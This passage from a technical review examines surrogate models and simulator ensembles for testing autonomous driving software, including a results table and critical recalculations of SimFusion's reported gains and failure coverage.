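2. Fit a model to 80% of the simulated inputs, and compute its mean absolute error e on the other 20%.
3. Draw a new input at random and predict its fitness, where a negative value means failure.
4. If the interval from the prediction minus e to the prediction plus e does not cross zero, record the prediction and return to step 3.
5. Otherwise simulate the input, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

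Suppose e is 2. A prediction of 8 gives the interval from 6 to 10, so the input counts as a pass without simulation. A prediction of −5 gives −7 to −3, which counts as a failure. A prediction of −1 gives −3 to 1, so the input has to be simulated.

Individual errors can exceed the mean absolute error, and about 42% of them do if the errors follow a normal distribution. In that case, an input with a prediction of 2.1 would count as a pass despite having a one-in-five chance of failing.

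Such mistakes were rare in the experiments by Jodat and colleagues. Their method fits seven kinds of model and uses whichever currently has the lowest error. On 12 requirements for fast simulations, it gave the wrong verdict for 1.4% of tests on average, compared with 2.0% for the best single kind of model.

They aimed to learn rules that describe when a system fails. Across 16 requirements, the rules predicted the verdicts of new random tests with 83% accuracy. Of the failures the rules predicted, 72% were real, compared with 57% for rules learned from random search with the same time budget. Chandar (2023), in *Machine-learning-Assisted Test Generation to Characterize Failures for Cyber-physical Systems*, reports that average accuracy improved by 16.9% over random search on 15 requirements.

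Engineers can use the rules to recognise failures caused by invalid inputs. For example, an autopilot cannot climb if the pilot holds the nose down with little throttle. According to the aircraft's handbook, 47 of the 56 autopilot rules described situations like this.

This method draws inputs at random and uses the surrogate to label them, so the surrogate's predictions don't affect which inputs come next. In Sorokin and colleagues' surrogate search, predicted fitness values help decide which scenarios survive and produce offspring.

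### Scenarios and results

Two scenarios tested Autoware Mini, a small Python version of the driving software Autoware, with CARLA as the detailed simulator. In emergency braking, a pedestrian crosses the road, and the software fails if the moving car comes within one metre of the pedestrian. In the cut-in scenario, a slower vehicle moves into the car's lane, and the software fails if the time to collision drops below half a second. The third scenario tested FrenetiX, a motion planner, on a motorway lane change in BeamNG.tech. FrenetiX fails if the car comes within half a metre of another vehicle or ends up more than two metres from its goal.

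Each method had six searches per scenario, lasting 3 hours for emergency braking, 2.5 for the cut-in and 6 for the lane change. The table gives averages per search, except for cluster coverage, which measures how many kinds of failure a method found.

| | Detailed only | Simple only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Emergency braking:** scenarios tried | 360 | 663 | 310 | 410 |
| Confirmed failures | 76 | 17 | 164 | 247 |
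| Cluster coverage | 60% | 23% | 11% | 94% |
| **Cut-in:** scenarios tried | 320 | 613 | 825 | 305 |
| Confirmed failures | 129 | 0 | 88 | 177 |
| Cluster coverage | 83% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| **Lane change:** scenarios tried | 70 | 273 | 267 | 118 |
| Confirmed failures | 16 | 6 | 37 | 44 |
| Cluster coverage | 77% | 22% | 55% | 88% |

The simple simulators were 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed ones but missed most failures. Before the searches, the researchers ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator. Both kinds gave the same verdict for 78.5% of the Autoware scenarios and 62.3% of the FrenetiX ones, but nearly all of these matching verdicts were passes. The simple simulator reproduced only 11% of the failures found in the detailed one for one driving system and 25% for the other.

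The surrogate search found more failures than detailed simulation alone in emergency braking and the lane change. Differences this large would arise by chance less than one time in thirty. The surrogate search found fewer failures in the cut-in scenario, but this result is less certain because such a difference would arise by chance about one time in four.

The surrogate saved many simulations in the lane-change and cut-in scenarios. In the lane change, the search with the surrogate tried 267 scenarios in the time that detailed simulation alone needed for 70, so the surrogate must have predicted the outcomes of roughly three-quarters of them, and of about 60% in the cut-in. In emergency braking, the search with the surrogate tried fewer scenarios than detailed simulation alone, so it can hardly have skipped any simulations. It found more failures there because 53% of its scenarios failed,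 compared with 21% for detailed simulation alone.

SimFusion had the highest average in every scenario, but its lead over the surrogate in the lane change is uncertain. Sorokin and colleagues mark that difference as statistically significant with a large effect. However, SimFusion's six searches found between 37 and 48 failures, while three of the surrogate's searches found 47, 50 and 56. A randomly chosen SimFusion search would beat a randomly chosen surrogate search only 56% of the time.

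The SimFusion count for emergency braking is also puzzling. Each search ran the detailed simulator 241 times on average, yet it produced 247 confirmed failures. Even if every detailed run had found a failure, some of the failures must have come from the simple simulator. But when the simple simulator ran alone, only 17 of its 663 scenarios were confirmed failures.

### Many failures of a few kinds

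To measure variety, Sorokin and colleagues described each failing run by features such as the smallest distance, the car's speed and its hardest braking. They pooled the failures from all four methods and grouped similar ones with the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN. A method's cluster coverage is the share of these groups that contain at least one of its failures. Coverage does not rise when a search finds the same kind of failure again, unlike the counts of distinct failures in the pedestrian studies.

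In emergency braking, the surrogate search found more than twice as many failures as detailed simulation alone, but its failures fell into 11% of the clusters, compared with 60% for detailed simulation. A tester who looked only at the failure count would have preferred the surrogate, even though it missed most of the kinds of failure that the other search found. Jodat and colleagues had warned that failure counts can mislead in this way. Their own method would have looked far better than its rivals on failure count, but the accuracy of the learned rules improved by only 2% to 14%.

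A search guided by a surrogate can easily miss kinds of failure that the surrogate doesn't predict. Suppose the braking software fails when the car is fast and the pedestrian steps out late, and also when the car is slow but its laser sensor misses the pedestrian. The surrogate's training runs include many failures of the first kind and none of the second. For a scenario with a slow car, the surrogate might predict that the car stays 4 metres from the pedestrian, with an error of 1 metre. The interval from 3 to 5 metres is well above the one-metre limit, so the search skips the simulation. Because the scenario looks safe, it also produces no offspring. A search that used only detailed simulation would have found the failure and tried similar scenarios.

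The opposite error can keep a search near one kind of failure. If the surrogate wrongly predicts an extreme collision, no simulation corrects the prediction, so the scenario can survive for many generations and produce many similar offspring. A few such predictions would be enough to narrow the search, so they could explain the emergency-braking result even though the surrogate skipped few simulations there.

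The surrogate's training may have made this worse. Sorokin and colleagues describe training it before the search, on the detailed runs of the 592 scenarios. Jodat and colleagues refit theirs after every new simulation, and none of the methods in the survey by Nejati and colleagues left a fitted surrogate unchanged during the search. Refitting would correct some errors near the simulated scenarios, but not in regions where the surrogate confidently predicts a pass. The low coverage is therefore evidence against this set-up, and a surrogate that learned during the search might do better.

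Coverage also depends on the clustering settings. After preliminary experiments, the researchers set the minimum cluster size to three failures for Autoware and six for FrenetiX; smaller values generally produce more clusters. SimFusion also contributed about half of the emergency-braking failures, so some clusters may contain only its failures, which would raise its coverage and lower the other methods' coverage. This effect cannot explain why the surrogate did worse than detailed simulation alone, because the surrogate contributed more failures than detailed simulation did.

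The lane-change result is the most sensitive to these settings. Its percentages appear to be multiples of one ninth, which would mean that detailed simulation alone reached seven of nine clusters and the surrogate reached five. A slightly different grouping could close that gap. The gaps in the other two scenarios are much larger.

### How much the agreement classifier adds

For emergency braking, SimFusion's classifier uses the seven scenarios most similar to the new one among those already run in both simulators. If the seven have equal weight and the simulators agreed on six, the estimated probability of agreement is 0.86, so the new scenario runs in the simple simulator. If they agreed on only five, the probability is 0.71, and the new scenario runs in the detailed simulator. Sorokin and colleagues argue that predicting agreement is easier than predicting how the whole driving system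 will behave.

The researchers also tested a version that chose the simulator at random. SimFusion found 17% more failures than this version for Autoware and 22% more for FrenetiX. They conclude that the gains come from the learned model and not merely from combining two simulators.

Their figures suggest that most of the gain came from the combination. In the lane change, SimFusion found 44 failures, 22% more than choosing at random, which must therefore have found about 36. Detailed simulation alone found 16, so about 20 of the 28 additional failures required no learning. Random choice also did about as well as the surrogate, which found 37. If the 17% applies to emergency braking, random choice found about 211 failures there and achieved nearly four-fifths of SimFusion's gain over detailed simulation alone.

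It is unclear why a random mixture helps so much when the simple simulator finds so few failures by itself. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the simulators rank scenarios differently and so lead the search to different places.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) presents an earlier method, MultiSim, which runs each scenario in two detailed simulators and looks for failures that occur in both. MultiSim discards a scenario if a trained classifier predicts a probability of disagreement above 0.7, whereas SimFusion sends doubtful scenarios to the detailed simulator. In tests on three lane-keeping systems, the classifier raised the average number of confirmed failures from 23.0 to 25.3, 15.5 to 15.8 and 4.1 to 8.3. The results varied so much between searches that the first two gains could easily be due to chance.

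The scenarios where MultiSim's classifier predicted that the simulators would disagree lay between the passing and failing ones. Discarding them is reasonable for finding failures that do not depend on the simulator, but would be a poor choice for a tester who wants to know exactly where failures begin.

A search can also vary the level of detail within one simulator. Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues did this by varying the frame rate in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*. Their method was up to 16.8% more cost-effective than ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

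### Time per failure with training included

SimFusion's classifier needs scenarios that have run in both simulators. Collecting them took 7.4 hours for emergency braking, more than twice as long as one search. The researchers spread this one-time work over all six searches, which raised SimFusion's time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds. The surrogate took 99 seconds, including training. Detailed simulation alone took about 142 seconds and needed no training.

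The 99 seconds may overstate the time the surrogate needs. The figure implies about nine hours of preparation for both runs in each pair, but the surrogate uses only the detailed run. Counting only the detailed runs would lower the figure to roughly 83 seconds.

With only one search, SimFusion would have taken about 152 seconds per failure including training, slightly more than detailed simulation alone. Training therefore saves time overall from the second search onward, provided that the driving software has not changed so much that the classifier needs new data.

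Choosing the simulator at random needs no training data. If it found 211 failures per search, it took about 51 seconds per failure, less than SimFusion's 62. SimFusion would need about 15 searches with the same classifier to bring its time per failure below that of random choice.

The search times exclude the later runs in the detailed simulator that confirm failures, which favours the methods that skip detailed runs during the search. In the lane change, each detailed run takes about five minutes. If half of the surrogate's 37 failures had only been predicted, confirming them would have added about an hour and a half to a six-hour search.

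### Failures that SimFusion missed

When a scenario that SimFusion sends to the simple simulator passes, the search accepts the result. Sorokin and colleagues re-ran a sample of these passes in the detailed simulator, where 20% failed in emergency braking and 16% in the lane change. Each emergency-braking search ran about 168 scenarios in the simple simulator, so it may have missed up to 34 failures in addition to the 247 it found. Each lane-change search may have missed up to 10.

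Errors of about this size could be expected from the classifier's training results. In cross-validation for emergency braking, the simulators disagreed on 21% of the scenarios where the classifier predicted agreement. Raising the threshold above 0.8 would reduce missed failures but send more scenarios to the detailed simulator.

A failure confirmed in one detailed simulator may not be real either. In the MultiSim experiments, the researchers took failing tests found with a single simulator and re-ran them five times in each of two others. On average, only 47% of the tests failed every time. SimFusion's failures needed to be confirmed in only one detailed simulator, so some may be specific to CARLA or BeamNG.tech.
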